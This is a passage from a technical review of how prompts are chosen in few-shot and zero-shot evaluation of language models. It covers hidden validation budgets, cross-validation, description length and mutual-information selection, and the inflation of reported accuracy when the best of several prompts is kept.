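The easiest procedure is to write one prompt that looks right and use it, which requires no labels beyond those in the training set. Logan and colleagues tested this approach, which they called "w/o Engineering", to see what a researcher gets without any search. They wrote one prompt for each of eight classification datasets and compared these with prompts from Schick and Schütze's papers by fine-tuning RoBERTa and ALBERT, another masked language model. Schick and Schütze's prompts scored best on average for both models. The intuitive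 prompts did noticeably worse, and even null prompts, which have no wording at all, won on more datasets than the intuitive ones.

It is hard to say why Schick and Schütze's prompts did better. They may write better prompts, but Logan and colleagues point out that they had not explained how they arrived at them and may have tuned them on large validation sets. Luck could also account for part of the gap, since there was only one intuitive prompt per task.

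Many researchers mix the two approaches. Gao and colleagues designed their manual prompts by intuition while looking at formats from earlier papers.

### Keeping the best scorer

Researchers can instead try several options on labelled data and keep the one that performs best. Gao and colleagues did this with validation sets the same size as their training sets (32 examples for film reviews and 96 for the six question types of TREC). They used these sets to choose training settings and to choose among templates that a second language model had generated. For each manual prompt, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size and checked the model at ten points during training, so they had 90 options to rank on as few as 32 examples.

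They did not use these small sets to choose the manual prompts. But the prompts that did best in their pilot study on SST-2 and SNLI are the same ones they used in the main experiments. They acknowledge that they developed the method on these two datasets, and say that their setup is close to true few-shot at least for the others.

The GPT-3 evaluation used larger validation sets. When a dataset had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few numbers of demonstrations on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. Their description of this procedure does not cover prompt wording, but they do mention trying several phrasings for WiC, a dataset that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. None worked well, and the reported score was 49.4% on a two-way choice.

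Other groups have concluded that Brown and colleagues tuned the wording too. Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho state in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings to improve validation accuracy, and two of GPT-3's authors gave feedback on that paper. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of tuning by running GPT-3 on RTE, a two-class entailment dataset, with ten prompts and no demonstrations. Brown and colleagues' published prompt scored 58.8%, while the other nine scored close to chance, with a median of 53.0%. Sanh and colleagues inferred that the published prompt was the best one found by tuning on the validation set.

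This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. RTE's validation set has 277 examples, so a score near 59% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the published prompt beats the median by only two standard errors. The same prompt scored 63.5% in the original paper, and nobody has explained the difference. OpenAI did not disclose which model its paid interface served, so that model may differ from the one in the paper.

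Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions, and wrote up to ten templates per dataset. For each dataset, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reports both the mean score over all templates, as an estimate of what a typical instruction would give, and the test score of the template that did best on a development set. The two scores are almost equal on the IMDB film reviews, at 94.1% and 94.3%, but on CB, an entailment dataset with three classes, they are 64.1% and 83.9%. The CB evaluation covered only 56 examples, so the gap of almost 20 points comes to 11 answers. The paper's headline result, that FLAN beats GPT-3 without demonstrations on 20 of 25 datasets, uses the best-template scores.

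### Averaging and combining

Sanh and colleagues reported results across all of each dataset's prompts instead of choosing one. They evaluated their model T0, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on many tasks written as prompts. They collected the prompts through an open call, which 36 people at 24 institutions answered, and asked mainly that each prompt be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. For each dataset, they reported the median score over its prompts and used the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) to measure robustness. This method needs no labels from the tasks under test.

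A median still depends on which prompts go into it. T0 did badly on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage. Its median was 33.7%, and guessing gives 25%. Wei, Bosma and colleagues had suggested that instructions are largely redundant on tasks that only ask a model to finish a text. Sanh and colleagues then reran HellaSwag with prompts that had no instructions, and the median rose 24 points to 57.9%. They did not pick a single best prompt, but they changed the kind of prompt after seeing a poor score.

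Papers on verbalisers often report a mean. In *Eliciting Knowledge from Pretrained Language Models for Prototypical Prompt Verbalizer*, Wei, Mo and colleagues (2022) ran four manual templates per dataset with three random seeds each, to reduce the bias from any one template. For prompt-based fine-tuning on AG's News with one training example per class, they reported a mean of 77.7%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and, in brackets, a best score of 85.7%. With 20 examples per class, these were 86.2%, 1.3 points and 88.0%. The number in brackets is the best of several runs, so readers cannot tell how much of it is due to a good template and how much to a lucky draw of training examples.

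PET avoids the choice by combining the models trained with the different prompts, four for MNLI and five for RTE. Gao and colleagues rebuilt these ensembles without PET's later steps on unlabelled data and compared them with their own single manual prompt. The ensemble scored 71.9% on MNLI, against 68.3% for the single prompt, and 69.2% on RTE, against 69.1%. Combining prompts needs no validation labels to pick one, but it multiplies the computation for training and for every prediction by the number of prompts.

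### Three meanings of "few-shot"

All these results can carry the label "few-shot" or "zero-shot", though the data behind them differ enormously. Perez, Kiela and Cho separated the cases by asking what data a researcher uses to estimate how well a learning procedure will do. Let A be the whole procedure, including the prompt, the training settings and the scoring rule. The goal is to find the A with the lowest expected loss on new examples,

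$$\mathrm{EL}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(A(D_{\text{train}});\, D_{\text{val}})\,\big]$$

where A(D_train) is the classifier that the procedure produces from a small training set, L is its loss on validation examples, and the average runs over random draws of both sets. (The full definition also averages over random factors such as the order of the training examples.) The three settings are:

- *Multi-distribution few-shot learning* estimates this loss on many small datasets from other tasks and then moves to the task of interest.
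- *Tuned few-shot learning* trains on a few examples but estimates the loss on a large validation set from the same task.
- *True few-shot learning* must estimate the loss from the few training examples themselves, for instance by holding some out in turn.

GPT-3's evaluation and FLAN's best-template figures are tuned. Other projects can be classified in more than one way. Sanh and colleagues used validation data from T0's training tasks to decide when to stop training, and called the result true zero-shot because they had used no examples from the test tasks. Under Perez, Kiela and Cho's definitions, choosing settings on other datasets is multi-distribution learning. That category also covers the settings that Gao and colleagues took from SST-2 and SNLI and applied to their other datasets.

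A large validation set weakens the claim that a method is few-shot, because validation examples take as much work to label as training examples. Someone with only 32 labelled examples can't reproduce a result that used 32 for training and another thousand to choose the prompt. Someone with the extra thousand could train on them too, so Perez, Kiela and Cho argue that a tuned few-shot method should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on all the examples combined.

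To measure how much extra validation data helps, Gao and colleagues kept the manual prompts and the 16 training examples per class the same and varied the number of validation examples used to choose the training settings. With no validation examples, they used fixed settings from Schick and Schütze.

| Validation examples | SST-2 (accuracy, %) | SNLI (accuracy, %) | TREC (accuracy, %) | MRPC (F1, %) |
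|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 70.2 |
| As many as for training | 92.7 | 77.2 | 84.8 | 74.5 |
| Ten times as many | 93.0 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 80.9 |

The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and F1 balances missed paraphrases against false alarms. All three rows would normally be called "16-shot", but on MRPC the bottom one uses 352 labelled examples and scores almost 11 points higher than the top one. Scores on TREC and MRPC varied by about 5 points between random draws of the data, so the exact gains are uncertain, but scores didn't fall on any of the four datasets with more validation data.

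Tuning the prompt on extra labelled examples can be reasonable. A researcher who can reach a model only through a paid interface may be unable to train it, and only a limited number of demonstrations fit into the input, so choosing a prompt is one of the few uses left for extra labels. A tuned prompt is also a more informative test of what the model can do when set up well. But the result then describes the model plus several hundred labels, and is little guide to how well the model would work for someone who starts with a handful.

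### Hidden budgets

Labels are harder to count when a prompt was tuned in an earlier paper. If one team tunes a prompt on RTE's validation set and publishes it, a second team that uses it to run its own method on RTE also benefits from those labels. The second team may honestly report a budget of 32 examples, but the true budget includes every example the first team used. Logan and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation on the few-shot examples alone, without looking at the final scores. This could not remove any tuning already in the prompts they had inherited, which were also their strongest.

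Averaging over templates doesn't remove the effect of selection either. Wei, Mo and colleagues averaged over four templates per dataset to avoid favouring one, but they followed two earlier papers in choosing the templates, so any selection in those papers still affects the mean.

Perez, Kiela and Cho faced the same difficulty in their tests of true few-shot selection. For each of three classification tasks, they chose among three or four prompts by Brown and colleagues and by Schick and Schütze. If those teams had already discarded prompts that worked poorly, the remaining prompts were better than those a newcomer would write. That would make true few-shot selection look better than it is, so it does not weaken the finding that such selection works poorly.

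Even a small correction to an inherited prompt can depend on labeled data. PET's entailment templates put the second sentence before the first. Gao and colleagues swapped the two when they rebuilt the PET ensemble, because they had found the original order to be worse. The swap was generous to the rival method, but it means that the baseline they reported includes a choice informed by scores.

A prompt taken from earlier work doesn't always keep its advantage, since the earlier team tuned it for a different model. Wei, Bosma and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts without tuning them for LaMDA-PT, the base model for FLAN. In Perez, Kiela and Cho's experiments on factual questions, prompts with the best test accuracy on one model transferred reasonably well to others of similar size, but less well as the difference in size grew.

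CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, shows how much labelled data can go uncounted when researchers choose prompts. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, so it needs a template and a name for every class, much as a language model does. Its high accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, counted as zero-shot. Perez, Kiela and Cho noticed in the released code that the CLIP team had tuned the templates and class names extensively on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP's developers reported a gain of about 5% from tuning the prompts alone. Someone with new, unlabelled photographs would have had to guess at the wording.

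A researcher may also work without a dataset, trying a prompt, reading the answers, and rewriting the prompt until the answers look right. Perez, Kiela and Cho count this as human supervision, since each judgement that an answer looks right serves as a label.

### How often researchers disclose the search

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, randomly sampled 20 papers on in-context learning from EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing. In six, the researchers reported using several prompts. In three, they stated that the score was the maximum over several prompts, but only one of those three papers gave the number of times they had used the validation set. Readers need that number because the best score from many tries overstates accuracy more than the best score from a few.

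With only twenty papers in the sample, the share of all such papers that openly report a maximum could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. It is also unclear from the count how many of the other fourteen teams used a single prompt and how many tried several without mentioning it. Even complete disclosure would cover only a team's own trials. As Yauney and Mimno note, benchmarks are reused across studies, so a researcher who uses a test set once may still be building on choices that others made with it.

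## Can a small validation set find the best prompt?

Consider two prompts for the same task, A with a true accuracy of 85% and B with 80%. A researcher labels 32 validation examples, scores both prompts on them and keeps the winner, tossing a coin after a tie. Only inputs on which exactly one prompt is right can separate the two. Suppose the inputs divide as follows:

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Change in A's lead over B |
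|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 10% | +1 |
| Only B is right | 5% | −1 |
| Both are right | 75% | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 10% | 0 |

Each validation example changes A's lead by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average. The variance of that change is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so its standard deviation is 0.384. Over 32 examples the lead averages 1.6 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 0.384 × √32 = 2.17. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve,

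$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.6}{2.17}\right) = \Phi(0.74) \approx 0.77$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Counting every possible outcome exactly gives the same 77%. A wins outright 69% of the time, the prompts tie 14% of the time, and B wins the other 16% or so. For A to win 95% of the time, the ratio in the brackets has to reach 1.645, which gives n = (1.645 × 0.384 / 0.05)², or about 160 examples.

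Picking between the two prompts at random would average 82.5%. Picking on 32 examples averages 83.8%, which closes a little over half of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With five examples, A is chosen 59% of the time, which closes about a fifth of the gap. In 44% of such draws, the prompts don't differ on any example and the choice is a coin flip.

The number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the accuracy gap between the prompts, and also with how often they disagree. If A were only 2.5 points better and the prompts still disagreed on 15% of inputs, 95% certainty would take about 650 examples. Two prompts with accuracies of 85% and 80% and independent errors would disagree on 29% of inputs, and the researcher would need about 310 examples instead of 160. The largest chat models would require even more labels. Distinguishing two formats that are one point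 apart and disagree on 5% of inputs would take about 1,350, though few people would care about a one-point difference.

### Five labelled examples and a dozen prompts

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho tested prompt selection in the true few-shot setting, where the only solved examples available for choosing a prompt are the few shown to the model. They used 41 relations from LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge. A relation is a type of fact, such as birthplace, and a prompt for it is a sentence with the answer missing ("The birthplace of Dante was ___"). Each relation had 12 prompts on average and at most 16. One was written by hand, and the others came from earlier work that had mined sentences from Wikipedia or paraphrased prompts by translating them into another language and back. The nine models ranged from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion,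 and each saw five solved examples per relation.

They compared two ways of getting a validation score out of so little data. *Cross-validation* holds out part of the labelled data, learns from the rest, tests on the held-out part and rotates. With one example held out at a time (the "leave-one-out" version used here), each of the N = 5 examples in turn becomes the question while the other four serve as demonstrations:

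$$\mathrm{CV}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(A(D \setminus \{i\});\, i\big)$$

Here A is a prompt, D the set of labelled examples and L the cross-entropy loss. *Minimum description length* puts the examples in a sequence and uses only the earlier ones as demonstrations for each new one:

$$\mathrm{MDL}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(A(D_{1:i-1});\, i\big)$$

The name comes from data compression. The summed loss is the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model, so the labels compress well under a good prompt. With either method, the researcher keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. The logarithmic loss matters with five examples because counting right answers would constantly produce ties, as in the coin-toss case above. Perez, Kiela and Cho also averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples, so that a lucky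 order could not decide the result.

Both methods did a little better than picking at random. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average and closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Some of the shortfall is probably an artefact, because the best prompt was the one with the highest accuracy on about 120 held-out facts, and the highest of several measured accuracies tends to overestimate the true one. The next section discusses this bias.

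Prompt selection was also unreliable on individual tasks, which the average doesn't show. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time, and the one chosen by description length about 55%. For the largest GPT-3, the figure for cross-validation was 50%. Across all sizes, selection had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%, and with the largest model the chosen prompt was 40% worse than average 5% of the time. Perez, Kiela and Cho suspect that larger models draw more complicated boundaries between answers and so need more examples to evaluate. To make selection safer, they penalised prompts whose cross-validation loss varied a lot between orderings of the examples, but this didn't help, as the chosen prompt beat the average prompt 51% of the time instead of 50%.

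The pattern held on three classification tasks with far fewer candidates. The entailment datasets RTE and CB had three manual prompts each, and the word-meaning task WiC had four, again with five labelled examples. The prompt chosen by cross-validation nearly always scored lower than the one picked on test accuracy, and often lower than the average of the candidates. Depending on the model, cross-validation beat the average 38 to 82% of the time on WiC and 1 to 83% of the time on CB. Noise alone can't explain a rate of 1%, so something in the five examples must consistently favour the wrong prompt for that model.

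### More examples, more computation, other criteria

By the two-prompt calculation, going from 5 labelled examples to 40 should raise the chance of picking the better prompt from 59% to about 79%. Perez, Kiela and Cho tested this with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement. One possible reason is that they also used the extra examples as demonstrations, which tends to make prompts perform more alike and leaves smaller differences to detect. They could not go much beyond 40 examples because the models accepted only about 1,500 words of input, though newer models accept far more.

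The accuracy of the chosen prompts also stopped improving with more computation, levelling off after a single pass through the model for description length and one pass per example for cross-validation. Two variants of the criteria, one that weights the model's orderings by how well they explain the data and one halfway between cross-validation and description length, chose prompts about as good as randomly chosen ones.

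Choosing training settings with only a few labels had the same problem. ADAPET is a prompt-based fine-tuning method whose developers had tuned it on validation data. Perez, Kiela and Cho kept its prompt fixed and used 32 labelled examples to choose when to stop training and what share of words to mask, from 16 combinations. On the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, the average combination scored 73.9 and the best 77.2. Combinations chosen by cross-validation averaged 73.0 and those chosen by description length 73.4, both slightly worse than choosing at random. With more labels, cross-validation needed over 2,000 to 3,000 examples to beat the average combination on two tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, it still hadn't done so at 9,000.

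Those numbers are far above the 160 in the worked case. The combinations probably differ by less than five points, and retraining the model also changes the score, even with identical settings. Validation examples can't average out the random variation in the final training run.

### Repeated random splits

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reported a more hopeful result in *FewNLU*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a masked language model, with the PET method on seven SuperGLUE tasks. For each task they searched up to 48 combinations of two learning rates, two training lengths, two checking frequencies and all the available manual prompts. They studied how best to divide 64 labelled examples between training and validation.

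Their proposal, Multi-Splits, randomly splits the labelled examples in half, trains on one half and validates on the other, and repeats this four times with new splits. Four-fold cross-validation trains on 48 examples and validates on 16, four times. To compare the methods, they measured the rank correlation between development and test scores over all the combinations. A correlation of 1 means that the development set ranks the options exactly as the test set does, and 0 means that its ranking is no guide to the test ranking.

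| Way of splitting | Correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 64 labels | Correlation, 32 labels | Test score, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 0.72 | 79.0 | 0.57 | 73.6 |
| Cross-validation | 0.44 | 78.7 | 0.31 | 74.6 |
| Minimum description length | 0.37 | 77.0 | 0.24 | 69.8 |

Multi-Splits gave the best correlation at both sizes, but the options it chose had nearly the same test scores as those chosen by cross-validation. It scored 0.3 points higher with 64 labels and 1 point lower with 32, while scores on single tasks varied by 1 to 5 points between runs. This is probably because Multi-Splits gives up training examples to get validation examples, and more training data helped considerably here. Doubling the labels raised its score by more than 5 points.

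Zheng and colleagues attribute the better correlation to more validation data, 128 examples over the four runs against 64. That can't be the whole reason, because the 128 include many of the same examples counted two or three times. Another cause may be that the training procedure checked the model at intervals on the development set and kept the version that scored best there. With 25 or 50 checks on 16 examples, nearly every option will score well at some point, so the scores bunch together near the top. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which has only one example to check, is the extreme case and did badly. Its correlations on BoolQ, RTE and WiC were −0.80, −0.51 and 0.20, and on RTE the chosen options scored 63.9% against 79.4% for Multi-Splits.

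The negative figures suggest a bias as well as noise. Removing a positive example from a balanced set leaves more negatives than positives, so a model that learns the label balance of its training examples will tend to get the held-out example wrong. The same could happen with demonstrations, since models tend to favour the label they have seen most often. This may be part of why leave-one-out did poorly on CB in the experiments with GPT models, though nobody has tested it there.

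### Why the two studies differ

If the candidates' development and test scores follow a joint bell curve, choosing the one with the best development score closes, on average, a share of the gap between the average and the best candidate equal to the correlation between the two scores. On that assumption, cross-validation in *FewNLU* would close roughly 31% of the gap with 32 labels and 44% with 64. Perez, Kiela and Cho measured 20 to 40% with five. These figures are similar, so the studies largely agree about cross-validation. Zheng and colleagues also propose a way of splitting the data that, by the same calculation, would close about 57 to 72% of the gap, although the benefit doesn't appear in their test scores.

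The designs still differ in ways that favour selection in *FewNLU*. Fine-tuning does not have to fit the labelled examples into the model's input, so each candidate was tested on a development set of 32 examples in every run, while each leave-one-out test on LAMA used one example. The candidates in *FewNLU* also differed more, whereas most of those on LAMA were paraphrases of each other. On RTE, five of PET's manual prompts scored 69, 61, 63, 63 and 80% with the same training settings. If the best prompt, which led by 11 points, gave different answers from the runner-up on a quarter of inputs, selection on 32 examples would pick it about nine times in ten. Cross-validation did as well as Multi-Splits on RTE, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.83. On BoolQ, where test scores varied less between prompts (a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 10 on RTE), the correlation for cross-validation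 was −0.05.

The prompts that *FewNLU*'s search chose fit this reading. Zheng and colleagues ran the search separately for three related fine-tuning methods. It chose the same prompt for all three on RTE, CB, WiC and COPA (a choice between two causes or effects), but not on BoolQ and two other tasks. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since COPA had only two prompts and the methods presumably saw the same labelled examples. Still, the choice was stable across methods on RTE and CB, where prompts mattered most.

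Both groups also found that stricter selection changed how methods rank against each other, which a later section takes up.

### Thirty-two examples in practice

Around 2021, prompt-based fine-tuning studies usually used 32 examples for training and 32 more for validation. This setup owes much to *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), which introduced P-tuning, a method that learns a prompt as a set of vectors instead of words. The paper criticized earlier few-shot work for validating on the full original development set, which it said made no sense for a few-shot claim. Its smaller validation set, later called "Dev 32", consists of 32 unused examples from the training set, according to *PTP* (2023), a later paper on learned prompts.

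They also compared several manual prompts in this setting. Few-shot scores had no obvious connection with a prompt's meaning, format or grammar, and they concluded that picking the best manual prompt from so few examples is hard. That conclusion favors their own method, because P-tuning is meant to replace manual prompts, but it agrees with the independent results above. Five of them later worked on *FewNLU*, which treats the single 32-example set as Multi-Splits with one split and higher variance.

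Gao and colleagues measured what a set of this size is worth for choosing training settings. With their manual prompts, as an earlier section reported, larger validation sets gave higher scores. They ran the same comparison for ordinary fine-tuning without prompts, and there a small validation set was sometimes worse than none:

| Validation examples | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
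| None (fixed settings) | 79.5 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| As many as for training | 81.4 | 48.4 | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| Ten times as many | 83.5 | 52.0 | 89.4 | 79.6 |

Averaged over the four datasets, choosing with the small validation set gained 1.2 points over fixed settings, and choosing with the large one gained 3.5. With manual prompts, the gains were 1.7 and 5.1. In both cases the gain from the small set was about a third of the gain from the large one. This comparison is rough because the fixed settings were not drawn at random and even the large set won't always find the best option. Gao and colleagues warned that searching for prompts with so few examples easily overfits.

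*FewNLU* gives a small example of this overfitting by varying how often training paused to check the development set. Across these frequencies, the development score's standard deviation was 2.4 to 3 points on three of the tasks, while the test score's was only 0.5 to 1.2. More frequent checks found versions of the model that suited the development examples but were barely better on new ones.

### Choosing a template to train on

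*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a 2026 master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, shows that choosing templates can go wrong even when labels are plentiful. Sadrieh instruction-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on 48 datasets, with up to 10,240 training examples and up to 512 validation examples from each. He first trained the models on several templates per dataset and noted which template did best on the validation data and which did worst. Then he trained new copies on a single template per dataset, choosing the best, the worst, a random one, or the first, second or third in the list.

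Training on the best-scoring templates gave Qwen3 moderate gains on unseen tasks and made Llama worse. The two models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of the datasets, and on the worst for about 43%. Choosing at random gave the steadiest results, and no model trained on a single template matched one trained on all of them. The validation score measured how well a model answers with a template, but it was used to choose which template is best to train on, and there is no strong reason for the two to match. The result is therefore weak evidence about choosing a prompt for testing, but it is a reason for caution about picking one template for fine-tuning based on its score before or during training.

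In the thesis, Sadrieh also measured how much the best template depends on the input, which matters for any method of selection. For each input, he took the difference between the highest and lowest score over all templates, then averaged these differences over inputs. The *interaction fraction* is the share of this average that the difference between the best and worst template on the whole dataset does not explain. It is 0 if one template is best and another worst on every input, and nears 1 if the best template changes from input to input. In the worked case at the start of this section, A and B differ on 15% of inputs but by only 5 points overall, so the fraction is 1 − 5/15, or 67%.

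Across 11 test datasets and four models, this fraction averaged 54%. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates fail on nearly everything, and over 70% on WiC and on ANLI, a set of difficult entailment questions. A high fraction means that templates disagree on many inputs but differ little overall, which is when a researcher needs the most labels to find the better prompt. It also limits the gain from choosing the best template, since even that template gets many inputs wrong that some other template gets right.

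### Selection without labels

Unlabelled inputs are usually cheap, and several selection rules use nothing else. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the template with the highest *mutual information* between the input and the model's answer. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer. They estimate it as

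$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

where p_i is the model's probability distribution over the classes for input i, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term is large if the answers, taken together, spread over the classes. The second is small if the model is confident about each one.

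For example, take four prompts on a set of film reviews, half of them favourable. The numbers are invented, and entropy is in bits:

| Prompt | p(positive), favourable review | p(positive), unfavourable review | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Always leans positive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
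| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reverses the classes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The rule rejects the second prompt, whose label words have a strong prior, and the third, whose output doesn't depend on the review. It can't distinguish the first from the fourth, which gets every review wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answers. Such reversals should be rare among prompts that a sensible person wrote, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend trying a couple of examples by hand first.

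They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and sentence completion, and estimated mutual information from 500 inputs per dataset. With the largest GPT-3, the template with the highest estimate beat both the mean and the median template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average it closed 90% of the gap between mean and best accuracy. Smaller models gave weaker results. Excluding WiC and COPA, the method chose an above-average template 83% of the time across the eight models tested, and every time for the two largest. On WiC, even the best template reached only 54% on a two-way choice, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

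The gap between 90% and 20 to 40% is large, even allowing for different tasks and templates. Accuracy on five labelled examples measures correctness directly but is very noisy, while mutual information over 500 unlabelled inputs has little noise but measures confidence and balance, which are only proxies for correctness. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the proxy works because a language model trained for about one pass over its data tends to be well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. They estimate that GPT-3 made 1.57 passes on average. Today's chat models go through much more training with other objectives, so the argument may not apply to them. The assumption was also contested at the time. Sorensen and colleagues note that earlier work on ordering demonstrations used the same measure of per-input entropy but treated high values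 as better, whereas they prefer low ones.

Prompts can also be ranked by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token on the filled-in template. A low value means that the model assigns the text high probability. The idea is that familiar wording elicits the right behaviour, and the ranking needs no labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* tested a similar rule on LAMA. Perez, Kiela and Cho reasoned that a good prompt should make the input and answer jointly probable, so they used that joint probability as their selection loss. The chosen prompts again performed about as well as random ones. This test differs from the label-free rule because it included the answers to five labelled examples and summed the loss over all tokens, which penalises longer templates. Still, the result suggests that the probability of the text adds little information about accuracy.

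Another way to choose a prompt, which needs no labels, is to pick the one that agrees most often with the rest. Suppose that three prompts for a two-class task are right 85%, 80% and 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The first two then agree on 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of inputs, the first and third on 64%, and the second and third on 62%. The average agreement of each prompt with the other two is 67.5%, 66.5% and 63%, which ranks them correctly. These averages differ much less than the accuracies do, so the method needs many inputs. It also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Prompts A and B at the head of this section agree on 85% of inputs, where independent errors would give 71%. When most prompts share a mistake, the method favors the ones that make it.

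The same signal can be used to combine prompts instead of choosing one. Sadrieh describes Ask Me Anything, a 2022 method that rewrites each input as several question-answering prompts and merges the noisy answers using weights estimated without labels. The merged answers did better than a single hand-tuned prompt.

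## How much does picking the best of several prompts inflate the result?

A researcher who scores five prompts on 32 validation examples and reports the best score is reporting a mixture. Some of the winner's lead is luck, because a prompt that happens to suit those 32 examples is more likely to win. This is the *selection bias*, the winner's validation score minus its true accuracy. The rest is the *tuning advantage*, the winner's true accuracy minus that of an average prompt from the same set. Write â for a measured accuracy, a for a true one, w for the winner and ā for the average true accuracy of the prompts. Then

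$$\hat a_w - \bar a = \underbrace{(\hat a_w - a_w)}_{\text{selection bias}} + \underbrace{(a_w - \bar a)}_{\text{tuning advantage}}$$

Scoring the winning prompt on fresh examples removes the selection bias, because those examples played no part in the choice. The tuning advantage remains, because the chosen prompt really is better. FLAN's lead of almost 20 points on CB with its best template contains little selection bias, because Wei, Bosma and colleagues chose the template on other examples. But a rival with a single prompt had no such tuning advantage.

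Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, make a similar distinction for any system tuned on benchmark examples. The winner's score describes one finished search, but a future user needs to know how well the whole procedure of searching with a given budget and using the resulting prompt performs on average on fresh data. That average includes the gain from tuning but excludes the luck that can raise the winner's score.

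### Five equally good prompts

Let every prompt have the same true accuracy a. Its score on n examples varies around a with a standard deviation of σ = √(a(1 − a)/n), and for moderate n it roughly follows a bell curve. Now take k such prompts and assume that their errors are independent. The highest of k draws from a standard bell curve lies below z only if all k draws do, which has probability Φ(z)^k. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, and its mean is

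$$\kappa_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The winner's score is therefore too high by κ_k σ on average. For five prompts, κ is 1.163.

If every prompt has a true accuracy of 85% and there are 32 validation examples, σ is 6.3 points, so the inflation is 1.163 × 6.3, or 7.3 points. The researcher would report about 92%. With 872 examples, the size of the SST-2 development set, σ is 1.2 points and the inflation is 1.4 points. Because the prompts are equally good, choosing among them gives no real improvement, and the chosen prompt would score 85% on average on a fresh test set.

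The bell-curve approximation gets worse as the best prompt's score nears 100%. For five prompts on 32 examples, it gives an inflation of 7.3 points, while the exact figure, found by counting every possible outcome, is 6.9. For 200 prompts on 32 examples, it gives 17 points, which would put the best score above 100%, but the exact figure is 14.

Whether the prompts' errors are independent matters more. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same hard examples. Errors shared by all five prompts raise or lower their scores together, so they don't affect which prompt scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variance is specific to each prompt. This halves the relevant standard deviation, and the inflation falls to 3.7 points on 32 examples and 0.7 points on 872.

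A researcher can read this off from how often the prompts disagree. If two equally accurate prompts disagree (one right, one wrong) on a share d of inputs, the difference between their scores has variance d/n. Each prompt contributes half of that, so the inflation is

$$\kappa_k \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two prompts that are each 85% accurate disagree on 25.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on 6.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.75. At a disagreement rate of 15%, as in the previous section's two-prompt example, picking the best of five prompts on 32 examples would inflate the reported accuracy by 5.6 points.

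The next table uses the bell-curve formula and assumes that all prompts are 85% accurate and make independent errors, so it is close to a worst case.

| Prompts tried | κ | Inflation, 100 examples (points) | Inflation, 872 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

Trying 200 prompts instead of two takes a hundred times the work but makes the inflation only about five times as large, because inflation grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of prompts. Inflation also shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluation examples. Picking the best of a handful of prompts on a set of about a thousand examples therefore usually inflates the result by at most 1 or 2 points, and by less when the prompts agree on most inputs.

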